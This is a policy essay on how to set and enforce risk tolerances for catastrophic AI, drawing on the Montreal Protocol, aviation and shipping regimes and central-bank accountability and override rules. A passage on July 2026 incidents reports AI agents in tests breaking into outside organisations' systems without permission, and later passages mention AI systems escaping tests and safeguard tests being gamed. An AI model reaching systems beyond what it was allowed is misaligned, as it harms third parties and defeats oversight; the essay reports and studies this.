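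This system depends on judges. In 2020 the Appellate Body issued its last report "for now", according to Third World Network, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A powerful state can therefore keep its formal commitments while disabling the body that interprets them.

### Ozone, aircraft and ships

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this without a new treaty because the Protocol lets them *adjust* the schedule for chemicals it already covers. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

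Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. They have considerable influence but cannot change the schedule. The parties therefore control both the goal and the main instrument, but can change the instrument more easily. This arrangement would suit an AI treaty whose members distrusted an independent body, although AI can change a lot in a year.

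Domestic law can also limit such a power. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court held that a later decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide was not law that American courts could enforce. If an AI treaty let a technical body change its thresholds, each country might need a national law to give those changes effect.

In aviation, each state must set an acceptable level of safety performance, expressed as targets for measurable indicators, such as at most two dangerous runway incidents per million flights. Regulators and airlines then decide how to meet the targets. Because aircraft cross borders, the Chicago Convention also has minimum standards. If a state's requirements for certifying an aircraft meet the minimum, other states must recognise the certificate. A state that cannot comply with a standard may notify the International Civil Aviation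 Organization of the difference, but other states may then refuse to recognise certificates that fall short.

Shipping comes closest to separating goals from instruments. Under IMO rules that took full effect in 2016, large new oil tankers and bulk carriers must have a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. Classification societies, private bodies that inspect and certify ships, write the detailed rules, such as how thick the steel must be. IMO auditors check that those rules meet the goals. The societies can improve their rules without a vote by governments.

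Shipowners pay the classification societies and can often choose between them, so this system has the same weakness as competing private verifiers for AI. The IMO's audits help because they check a society's rules before anyone builds a ship to them. The audits also draw on long experience, since engineers can calculate how waves weaken steel and inspect old ships for cracks. Auditors of rules for AI safeguards would have much less evidence.

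### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The parties would ban its development until they judged it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

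The draft creates a technical body led by a director-general and, above it, an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty, including the ban | Executive Council | United States or China |
| Change the computation thresholds | Technical body | United States or China |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-general, for 30 days | United States or China, after 30 days |
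| Approve a medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors | Either inspector |
| Allow larger runs for uses such as medicine | Technical body | United States or China |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Executive Council | United States or China |

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also don't know how much computation would be dangerous, so they chose a low figure. As with other zero limits, this figure determines how much risk the parties actually accept.

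Scher and colleagues argue that requiring agreement between the United States and China protects the treaty from pressure to relax its limits. But the same requirement makes the limits hard to tighten. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the permitted ability the same after two years, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10²³, and either country could refuse. The draft restricts research that makes training more efficient, which should slow the decline but may not stop it.

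The emergency power has a similar weakness. If the director-general lowers a threshold because of a new danger, the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. A safer rule would keep the lower threshold until both agreed to raise it. However, governments might refuse to sign a treaty that let an official restrict their AI industries indefinitely, so the 30-day limit may be necessary for the director-general to have any emergency power at all.

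The director-general has some independence, with a four-year term that the Executive Council can end early only by consensus. Neither power could dismiss the director-general on its own, although each could veto the technical body's ordinary decisions. The technical body would have less control over its instruments than the Bank of England has over interest rates. It is more like the Montreal Protocol's panels, but it could act first in an emergency.

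Other countries would have even less influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would bind them once the Executive Council agreed. Scher and colleagues justify this by the need for speed and by American and Chinese dominance in AI. They allow for more Council members, though each new member with a veto would make the rules harder to adapt. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips.

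### The Manchester Compact and the US–China dialogue

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, which he called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
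3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to secure agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international technical standards earlier, in time for the next G20 meeting in Miami.

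This reverses the order that the Appellate Body described, because experts will propose instruments before governments have chosen a level of protection. The first guardrail comes closest to a goal, but it includes no probability. If experts wrote a standard that required developers to show that people could shut down a model in 99 percent of tests, they would have chosen how much failure to accept. They could avoid this by estimating the risk under several possible standards and letting governments choose.

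There is some reason to start with the standards, since governments can hardly choose a sensible level without knowing what safeguards can achieve. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the Institute warned Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

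Governments are far from agreeing that a common level is even needed. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" global control of AI. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed a Norwegian and Finnish initiative to draw up global rules. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* notes that Britain did not join them, although Burnham promised to bring such initiatives together through the G20. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's effort needs the United States and China to take part.

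Those two powers have begun separate talks. After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, and these talks resemble the early ones, which start with declarations and shared information and then add advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. An incident channel can keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not commit either government to a level of risk.

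### One risk, different tolerances

Each state can choose its own level of protection against salmon disease because it can stop fish at the border. Canada can accept more risk without imposing it on Australia. Border controls offer no such protection against catastrophic AI risk, so one state's tolerance affects all the others.

Suppose three states would accept different yearly risks of a global catastrophe. State A accepts 100 in 100,000, B accepts 10 and C accepts 1. Without a treaty, each lets its own developers create as much risk as it is willing to accept. If the risks are independent, the total is about 111 in 100,000. This is more than A accepts, so even the most permissive state has a reason to negotiate.

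| Arrangement | Total yearly risk (per 100,000) | States bearing more risk than they accept |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | About 111 | A, B and C |
| Common level, set at B's tolerance | 10 | C |
| Strictest party's level | 1 | None |
| National levels with a floor | About 7 | C |

Under a common level, all three states share one limit on the total risk. This treats them equally, but the voting rule largely determines the result. If tightening the limit requires unanimity, A can keep it high. Under a majority vote, B and C can outvote A, which may then leave. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by giving developing countries extra time and money. With AI, extra time would be dangerous if it let a country build a catastrophic model, but access to safe models and computing power could serve as compensation.

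The treaty could adopt the strictest party's level, so that nobody has to bear a risk their own government rejects. This is the fairest arrangement if consent matters most, since people in C did not choose A's tolerance. But it gives one state control over everyone else's AI. A state with no AI industry could demand almost zero risk and lose little, or exaggerate its fears to hold back a rival.

When the parties disagree, a veto favours caution if nothing may proceed without approval, but it favours risk if everything may proceed until they forbid it. Scher and colleagues' draft includes both cases. For medium-sized training runs, the stricter of the American and Chinese inspectors prevails. But when the technical body wants to lower a threshold, the more permissive power can refuse.

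Under **national levels with a floor**, the parties agree on a minimum level of protection and let each state be stricter, as in aviation. In the example, the treaty limits each state's developers to a third of B's tolerance, or about 3.3 in 100,000. C limits its own developers to about 0.3, but the total risk is still about 7, seven times what C accepts. Even if C banned AI, the total would fall only to about 6.7.

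A floor works well for harms that stay mostly within one country, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. For catastrophic risk, the best arrangement is probably a common limit on total risk, with each state free to impose stricter rules on its own developers. States could set this limit under a voting rule modelled on the Montreal Protocol's, requiring approval from both the leading AI powers and the other countries, so that neither group could choose the risk for both. Governments would also have to decide how to divide the total among themselves, since each country's share would affect its economy and military strength.

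None of these arrangements binds a state that refuses to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would go much further, allowing sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. This could stop a state with a high risk tolerance from endangering everyone else, but it could also start a war over a mistaken estimate.

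Some apparent disagreements about tolerance may be disagreements about facts. Two governments might both accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 but believe different estimates of what a model would do. An expert panel from both countries could examine the evidence and publish a range of estimates, as the ozone panels do for chemicals. If the governments still disagreed after accepting the same range, they would know they had to negotiate the tolerance itself.

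## Establishing that the target was missed and calling the body to account

Experts who choose their own instruments have to answer for the results. Fischer argued in 1995 that a central bank is accountable only if there are "definite consequences of failing to achieve the goals". New Zealand's governor had precise accountability to the finance minister, the Federal Reserve had general accountability to Congress, and the Bundesbank was accountable to the public. Fischer expected precise accountability to elected officials to work best. Britain and New Zealand have both tried this approach, with very different penalties.

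### Britain's open letters

When inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the Bank of England's governor must write to the chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what the letter must cover: the outlook and the reasons for the miss, the committee's response and how long it intends to take, the trade-off it has made between inflation and output, and how this meets the government's objectives. If inflation is still that far from target three months later, the governor writes again. Under the October 2026 remit, the letter appears with the minutes of the committee's next meeting, so that members have time to agree on a strategy first.

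The governor wrote at least 14 of these letters between March 2022 and September 2026. Four date from 2022, when the inflation figures behind them rose from 5.5 to 11.1 percent; HM Treasury (2022) published the first. Two more came in the first half of 2023, the second of them in the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor* (2023). A trading calendar, Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, lists eight since then. Inflation of 11.1 percent required one letter, just as 3.1 percent did, and nine of the 14 date from the two years ending in March 2024, so the count mostly reflects how long inflation stayed high.

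On 21 September 2023, Bailey (2023) reported to Chancellor Jeremy Hunt that inflation had been 6.7 percent in August and that the committee had kept its interest rate at 5.25 percent. Hunt's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2023), called the commitment to the 2 percent target "iron-clad" and described halving inflation that year as the government's own priority. Hunt, who was supposed to judge the Bank's record on inflation, had therefore taken on some responsibility for inflation himself.

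The letter of 30 April 2026 followed inflation of 3.3 percent in March. Bailey (2026) mainly blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised the average price of petrol from 130 to about 157 pence a litre. But energy directly contributed only 0.3 points to inflation, which was enough to trigger the letter, and most of the overshoot had other causes, including services inflation of 4.5 percent. The committee kept its interest rate at 3.75 percent. Bailey promised a return to target "in the medium term" and listed the factors that would affect the timing, but gave no date. New Zealand's committee was more specific in September 2026, when inflation there was 4.1 percent. In a statement reprinted by Toplis (2026) in *Economy Watch*, it said it expected inflation to return to its 1–3 percent band by mid-2027 and to the midpoint later that year.

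Bailey wrote again on 17 September 2026, after inflation of 3.1 percent in August. The committee voted 6–3 that day to keep its rate unchanged, and the Bank now expected inflation to pass 4 percent in early 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Bank of England shifts tone toward rate hikes* (2026).

The letters probably don't change much. HM Treasury describes them as a formal mechanism of transparency and accountability. Redwood objects in *The Bank of England writes another letter* that the exchange makes the chancellor part of the decision, which blurs the Bank's responsibility. The committee left interest rates unchanged on all three occasions above, and Khaleej Times notes that inflation exceeded the target in all but three months of the five years to September 2026. Energy shocks explain some of that, and nobody can observe what the committee would have done without the duty to write.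 The letters would probably have more effect if each one contained a date, because the committee would then have to explain any delay in the next one.

### New Zealand's removal clause

New Zealand's penalty was much heavier, since the government could dismiss the governor. The Croaking Cassandra blog post *Thinking about the MPC* describes the Reserve Bank's Board under the 1989 Act as designed almost solely to hold the governor to account, with the power to recommend dismissal.

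The first test came within months of Fischer's paper. Inflation peaked at 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 1995, above the target band, which was then 0 to 2 percent, according to *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The government immediately asked for an explanation. The governor, Don Brash, took "full responsibility" for acting too late, but he called the breach temporary and refused to resign. The finance minister, William Birch, supported him.

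In April 1996, with a second breach approaching, the Board wrote to Birch recommending that Brash stay. Inflation was 2.3 percent in the figures published that October, just after an election. In December the new coalition kept Brash as governor and agreed with him to widen the band to 0–3 percent, which brought 2.3 percent within the target.

There were good reasons for this. Holding inflation within such a narrow band had required interest rates above 9 percent and a sharp rise in the New Zealand dollar, which hurt exporters. But the episode shows that the threat of dismissal was weaker than it looked, because the minister who could carry it out could also agree to a new target.

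The Bank also had some control over the figure used to judge it. The 2.2 percent was "underlying" inflation, while the ordinary consumer price index had risen by 4.6 percent. Much of the difference came from mortgage costs, which the Bank's own interest rate increases had pushed up, so counting them would have penalised it for fighting inflation. The national statistics office published a series without interest costs. But the Bank decided which other shocks were large enough to leave out, and at various times it excluded oil and timber prices. *Part IV. New Zealand* describes this as the most problematic part of the arrangement.

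Outsiders could see little of how the Board supervised the governor. When a journalist asked for the minutes of its meeting of 14 December 1995, the Ombudsman's *Request for minutes and any report of meeting of Reserve Bank Board* found good reason to withhold them, because releasing private positions could have confused financial markets and the Bank needed vigorous internal debate. In 2001 the economist Lars Svensson recommended that a non-executive director chair the Board. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RB Response To The Svensson Report* records that the non-executive directors agreed.

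Svensson also reviewed the Bank's decisions, and his judgments did not match whether it had met its target. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank Submission On Monetary Policy Review* quotes his conclusions. He found that the Bank had been somewhat slow to raise interest rates in 1992–93, but considered this mistake "not unreasonable considering the circumstances". He judged that its policy in 1995 and 1996, when it missed the target, had been appropriate or slightly too tight. He was most critical of the period from mid-1997 to March 1999, even though inflation in the year to June 1998 was close to the middle of the band. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Annual Report 1998* (1998), the governor attributed that result mostly to decisions made in 1996, and added that nobody would know for another year or two whether the latest decisions had been right.

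### Why a miss is harder to establish for AI

Officials in New Zealand could tell when inflation had left its target band. An AI regulator could exceed its risk tolerance for decades without any visible sign, since even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

A catastrophe would be evidence, but not proof, that the regulator had exceeded the tolerance. Suppose observers think there is a 90 percent chance that a regulator is keeping the yearly risk at its limit of 1 in 10,000, and a 10 percent chance that it has let the risk rise to 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe happens that year, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the regulator let the risk rise goes from 10 to about 53 percent. There is still about a 47 percent chance that it met its target.

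If ministers dismissed the regulator's head after every catastrophe and only then, they would sometimes punish good work and almost never punish bad work. They need to know what went wrong, and there are four main possibilities.

| Failure | Evidence that would point to it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was too lax | The risk was within the limit, but legislators no longer think the limit was acceptable | Legislature |
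| The regulator chose its instruments badly | The developer obeyed the rules, but the evidence available at the time implied a risk above the limit | Regulator |
| A developer broke the rules | Records show that it switched off a safeguard, hid a test result or released a different model from the one tested | Developer, and the regulator if it failed to check |
| The unlikely happened | The developer obeyed the rules, a new estimate is still within the limit, and the risk model included what happened | Nobody for the event, though the regulator must show its evidence |

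Suppose a regulator approved a model because its safeguards stopped 99.9 percent of attempts at misuse, and then an attacker got past them and killed thousands of people. Investigators test the safeguards again. If they still stop 99.9 percent and the other estimates also hold up, the attack was probably bad luck. If they stop only 99 percent, ten times as many attempts get the model's help as the regulator expected. In that case, if the developer had turned off a filter to save money, it broke the rules. If the filter was on but the regulator's testers had tried only simple attacks, the regulator chose a bad test.

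Evidence alone cannot distinguish bad luck from a lax goal, because in both cases the risk was within the limit. The goal was lax if people would no longer accept that limit after seeing the harm. A legislature that set a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 accepted that a catastrophe might happen, but afterwards it may find it easier to blame the regulator than to admit this.

Several failures can also occur together, as when a developer breaks a rule that would have been too weak even if followed. Investigators would then have to estimate how much each failure contributed.

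Hindsight makes investigators too harsh on the regulator, because a path to disaster that nobody had considered looks obvious afterwards. Svensson avoided this by judging the Bank's early mistake against the circumstances of the time. Investigators of an AI catastrophe could do the same only if the regulator had kept a copy of each approved model, its safeguard settings, the test results and the dated risk estimates. The dissenting opinions in the illustrative remit would also help. If a member of the regulator's staff had warned in writing about the attack and nobody had investigated, the regulator would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

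### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had reached outside systems without permission. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The known harm from these incidents is far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that count as a catastrophe under American state laws.

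No legislature had set a target, so no public body had missed one. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August.

The first public report of the attack on Hugging Face came from Hugging Face itself, on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Anthropic reported its own cases, the earliest about three months after the tests had begun to go wrong. Regulators discovered neither the attack nor Anthropic's cases.

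The companies were also the first to answer for it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and published a technical report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. Politicians followed in September, when the Commission publicly warned AI providers and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Both focused on the companies' conduct. No minister or official had to explain why the public had been exposed to too much risk, because nobody had agreed beforehand how much was acceptable.

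If a regulator with the illustrative remit had existed, the incidents would have looked most like a failure of instruments, because the tests gave the agents a way to do harm. They might also have been breaches of its rules if the regulator had required companies to isolate their tests. Bad luck is a weak explanation because two companies had similar accidents within a few months.

The regulator still could not have concluded that catastrophic risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year. It would have needed to know how many tests the companies ran and to estimate how often a breach could lead to mass deaths. Breaches of four organisations would mean a rate of 0.4 percent if the companies ran 1,000 tests, but 0.004 percent if they ran 100,000. The incidents could show that a risk model was wrong to assume that isolated tests stay isolated, but the regulator would then have had to recalculate the rest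 of the model.

### Substitutes for the inflation figure

A legislature could ask for indicators that change more often than catastrophes happen, such as the number of *near misses*. In a near miss, an AI system might escape a test or an attacker might get past a safeguard, but nobody suffers serious harm. Each near miss also shows something about how a disaster could begin.

The easiest way for a company to lower its count of near misses is to stop looking for them. Suppose 40 near misses happen in a year and a company notices half of them, so it reports 20. The next year it improves both its safeguards and its monitoring, so only 30 happen and it notices 90 percent. It then reports 27 and appears to have become less safe. A company that cut its monitoring budget would seem to improve. Companies can also define a near miss narrowly, such as by leaving out incidents that their staff stopped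 within an hour.

A regulator could secretly stage harmless incidents to find out what share of them a company notices, and use that share to correct the count. It could also compare companies' reports with those of victims, which would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Lighter penalties for incidents reported promptly, and heavy ones for those concealed, would give companies less reason to hide them.

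A second indicator is the rate at which safeguards fail tests after the regulator has approved them. Unlike near misses, test failures do not depend on how many attackers try that year. But whoever runs the tests can repeat them until a model passes. A dangerous model with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer can also train a model on the test questions, which can raise its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

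The regulator can cheat too, by replacing difficult tests with easier ones or deciding that certain failures do not count. New Zealand's central bank could similarly decide which price shocks to exclude, but anyone could still look up the ordinary consumer price index. To prevent such cheating, the legislature could require the regulator to register each test in advance and publish every result, including abandoned attempts. A separate body could keep some tests secret and reuse them each year to make the results comparable.

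**Independent re-estimates of risk** come closest to measuring the target itself. A second team would recalculate the yearly probability of catastrophe from the same evidence. If its estimate differed widely from the regulator's, legislators would know that the official figure depended on disputed assumptions.

A regulator that chooses the second team can pick one likely to give a favourable estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and three teams would estimate the risk at 1 in 20,000, 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 2,000. Only the first estimate is within the limit, but a regulator that hired just that team could claim independent confirmation. Teams that know the official figure may also stay close to it, either because it influences them or because they want to be hired again. Parliament's audit office could instead appoint several teams, withhold the official estimate from them while they work,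 and publish all their results. The teams might still make the same mistake, especially if they all trained in the same small field or relied on the same companies for data.

These indicators are harder to game in combination, because a trick that improves one often leaves the others unchanged. A company that stopped looking for near misses would report fewer of them, but it would not pass more of the secret tests. If reported near misses fell while test failures and outside estimates rose, the regulator would have reason to inspect the company's monitoring.

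A legislature could require the regulator to write an open letter to the responsible minister whenever a near miss exceeded a stated severity, an approved safeguard failed a registered test, or an outside estimate exceeded the limit. In the letter, the regulator would have to state which of the four failures it suspected, what it was doing in response, and when it expected to finish. The minister would have to reply and say whether the goal itself needed to change. The triggers should be in the remit, so that the regulator cannot redefine a miss after one has occurred.

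Dismissal is better suited to misconduct than to bad outcomes. The head of the regulator could lose the job for hiding an estimate, ignoring a documented warning or failing to investigate a near miss. Investigators can establish any of these without waiting for a catastrophe. However, a cautious official could keep perfect records while approving dangerous models. The outside estimates would be the main protection against that, and a regulator whose risk estimates were repeatedly far below everyone else's would have to justify them or be replaced.

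## Overriding the expert body

An *override* is a legal power that lets elected politicians replace or suspend an expert body's decision. They need one to change a decision they think is wrong today, because dismissing the head of a regulator after it misses its target leaves that decision in place. New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Australia all have an override for their central banks.

| | New Zealand | Britain | Canada | Australia |
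|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government can change | The bank's objective | Monetary policy | Monetary policy | The bank's policy |
| Trigger | None stated | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | A disagreement that talks have not settled |
| Publicity | Official website and gazette | An order that goes before Parliament | Official gazette, immediately | The order and both sides' statements, within 15 sitting days |
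| Duration | Up to 12 months, renewable | Three months at most | Whatever period the directive specifies | No fixed limit |
| Parliament's role | Can disallow the order | Both Houses must approve within 28 days, or the order lapses | Receives the directive within 15 days | Receives the documents, but need not vote |

No government appears to have used any of the four.

New Zealand's clause is the only one limited to changing goals. The Parliament of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* (2021) lets the government replace the objective of price stability or add others to it, and the bank's committee then decides which interest rate serves the new objective. The finance minister can also direct the bank to trade foreign currency to influence the exchange rate. The bank can refuse if it thinks this would conflict with price stability, and the minister can then insist only if the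 government publicly changes the objective. Most other ministerial directions cannot require a particular result for a particular person.

Britain's clause dates from 1998 and replaced a much wider power over monetary policy. From 1946 the Treasury could give the Bank of England any direction it thought necessary in the public interest, and it did not have to publish the direction. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) describes how such a broad power attracted requests to use it. In 1953 a member of Parliament wanted the Treasury to speed up new banknotes bearing the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. In the 2007 crisis Chancellor Alistair Darling asked whether he could use the power to direct the Bank's emergency lending. His officials thought this might be legal, but he feared that a public row with the governor would be disastrous.

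The 1998 test is stricter but still vague. When Parliament debated it, a Treasury minister doubted that Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would have been extreme enough, but thought the Gulf War's effect on oil supplies might have been.

Canada's clause grew out of the Coyne affair. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept money tight while unemployment was high, and in 1961 the government tried to remove him. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his post vacant, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could openly overrule the bank if they disagreed, and Parliament wrote this into law in 1967. According to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada, the directive must be in writing and in specific terms. A minister therefore can't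 ask informally for looser policy and leave the governor to take the blame.

### Australia's attempt to repeal its override

An independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the government's power to override the bank, and a 2023 government bill would have done so. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, a committee report, sets out the arguments. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, pointed out that the power had never been used and said that similar countries had nothing comparable. A Treasury official listed New Zealand among the countries without an override, although New Zealand's Act clearly contains one.

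Opponents of repeal thought governments would find worse ways to get what they wanted. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor, expected hastily written legislation in a crisis. Richard Denniss of The Australia Institute, a think tank, expected ministers to put private pressure on board members. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled the 1930s, when the central bank refused to lend to a government that wanted to spend more, and the government had no way to overrule it.

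The opponents succeeded in keeping the override. The Coalition, then in opposition, withdrew its support for the bill in September 2024, so the government needed the Greens' votes. The Greens first demanded an immediate cut in interest rates, which the government could hardly have ordered without the override. According to Investor Daily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*, they eventually settled for keeping the override. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* removed only a neighbouring provision about keeping the government informed, and replaced it with a similar one.

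### Objection and revocation in the EU

Under Article 97 of the AI Act, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by the Commission, such as a change to the computation threshold for systemic risk, by objecting within three months. Either can extend this period by three months, and the act can enter into force sooner if both say they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. Otherwise, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end.

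An objection keeps the old rule in place but does not let the legislators write a new one. This protects the public if the Commission wants to exempt more models, but an objection can block a stricter rule just as easily. Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force, so a Parliament that missed the deadline for objecting would need new legislation to undo a bad act, which only the Commission can propose. A decision to recall a single model is not a delegated act, so neither power applies to it.

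### Lohmann's model

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that appoints Rogoff's conservative central banker but keeps the power to overrule the banker's decisions. Such a banker does too little to protect output after a bad shock. In the model, overruling the banker has a downside for the government, such as the embarrassment of having to explain itself in public.

A simplified example, which leaves out wage expectations, shows the effect. Suppose a shock of s points must be divided between higher inflation and lost output. If inflation takes x points, society's loss is

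L = x² + (s − x)²

Society would prefer to split the shock, s, evenly between inflation and output. The banker gives output only a quarter of the weight that society does, so he or she lets inflation absorb only a fifth of the shock. Overruling the banker would reduce society's loss by 0.18s². Assume that doing so would impose a loss of 4.5 on the government, in the same units.

| Size of shock | Inflation the banker prefers | Gain from overruling | Inflation the banker allows |
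|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 3.5 |

For shocks below 5 points, the government would gain less than it loses by overriding the bank, so it leaves the bank alone. At 10 points it would step in, but the banker foresees this and allows 3.5 points of inflation instead of 2, which is just enough that the government no longer gains by overruling. In Debelle and Fischer's summary, the bank responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones. If the government lost nothing by overruling the bank, it would in effect make every decision itself, and its old temptation to inflate would return.

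In this model the government never has to use its power, because the threat is enough. The fact that Australia's clause has never been used is therefore a weak reason to repeal it. But governments would also leave a power unused if using it would be so damaging that no central bank took the threat seriously, and Darling's experience in 2007 suggests this can happen. Nobody can tell from the record alone which explanation is right.

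### Should politicians be able to overrule an AI regulator?

Lohmann's cost of overriding the bank works because a government gains a lot from intervening only when the bank's policy is doing a lot of harm. With AI, a government could also gain a lot from intervening because a large company has threatened to move abroad or a rival state has released a better model, though neither event makes the domestic model any safer. Suppose two countries each limit their developers to a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000, for a total of about 20 in 100,000. If one doubles its limit to get ahead and the other follows, the total rises to about 40 in 100,000 and neither gains a lead. Each might have kept to its limit if it had known that the other government could not change its own.

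The power to override experts can also weaken them when no one uses it. In the example, the banker allowed an extra 1.5 points of inflation without an order that Parliament could debate. An AI regulator that expected ministers to overrule it could likewise approve a model it would otherwise have held back, and the public would see an ordinary approval. The independent risk estimates discussed earlier would help reveal this, but only if the outside teams producing them did not fear the same ministers.

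An expert body can be too lax or too strict. Its members may come from the industry they regulate and trust a weak test, or they may block useful medical models for years because nobody blames them for delayed cures.

Abolishing the override does not stop politicians from interfering either. Salib and Skinner compare Britain with the United States, where the Treasury has no legal power to overrule the Federal Reserve on monetary policy, but presidents have put informal pressure on it. They suggest that a narrow, published override with legislative oversight may protect a central bank better than having few legal rules on the subject. The American government's forced suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 also supports this view. Because the government had no override designed for AI, it used export controls, which were written for another purpose.

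A parliament that can amend the regulator's law can eventually overrule the regulator. Designing a good procedure for doing so in advance therefore makes more sense than trying to forbid intervention.

### An override for AI

The following clause is an illustration. It treats a decision to allow more risk differently from a decision to allow less.

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| What politicians may change | The tolerance, or a single release decision | The tolerance only, for all developers |
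| Who decides | A minister | The legislature |
| When it takes effect | Immediately | 60 days after the vote |
| When it ends | After 30 days, unless the legislature extends it | After 12 months, unless the legislature votes again |

**Goals or single decisions.** New Zealand's approach has a clear advantage for AI, because a government that can change only the general risk tolerance cannot do a favour for one company. It doesn't help, though, when ministers accept the tolerance but distrust the regulator's estimate of a model's risk. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the regulator estimates a model's risk at 1 in 50,000 while the government's own scientists estimate it at 1 in 1,000. To stop the model by changing the goal, the legislature would have to make the limit more than five times as strict for every developer. Suspending the model's release would affect only that model and give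 the regulator time to examine the disagreement.

If ministers could also approve a single release, every company with a blocked model would have a reason to lobby them. A government that wants to allow such a model should have to raise the limit for everyone and defend the new figure.

**Loosening and tightening.** Delay can be expensive. If a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, a mistaken 30-day suspension costs about $1.6 billion. That is more than the $1 billion expected cost of releasing it with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost of release rises to $10 billion. The better argument for treating loosening and tightening differently is that a government can end a mistaken suspension but may be unable to undo a mistaken release.

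A minister could still abuse the power to suspend, for example by delaying a political opponent's company. The 30-day limit reduces this danger, and courts should be able to review the minister's reasons. Suspension can also increase risk if hospitals and power companies need the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The order could exempt these users if the regulator has approved their access.

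Temporarily loosening the risk tolerance can allow irreversible actions, a problem that does not arise with interest rates. The higher tolerance would expire after 12 months, but a developer could publish a model's weights in the eleventh month and nobody could retrieve them. A temporary loosening should therefore cover only models that the developer runs itself and can withdraw.

A British direction can take effect at once, but even an immediate override of an AI approval may come too late. If a developer publishes a model's weights in the morning, a suspension that afternoon achieves almost nothing. The regulator should have to announce each approval perhaps 14 days before it takes effect, so that ministers can act while the developer still controls the model.

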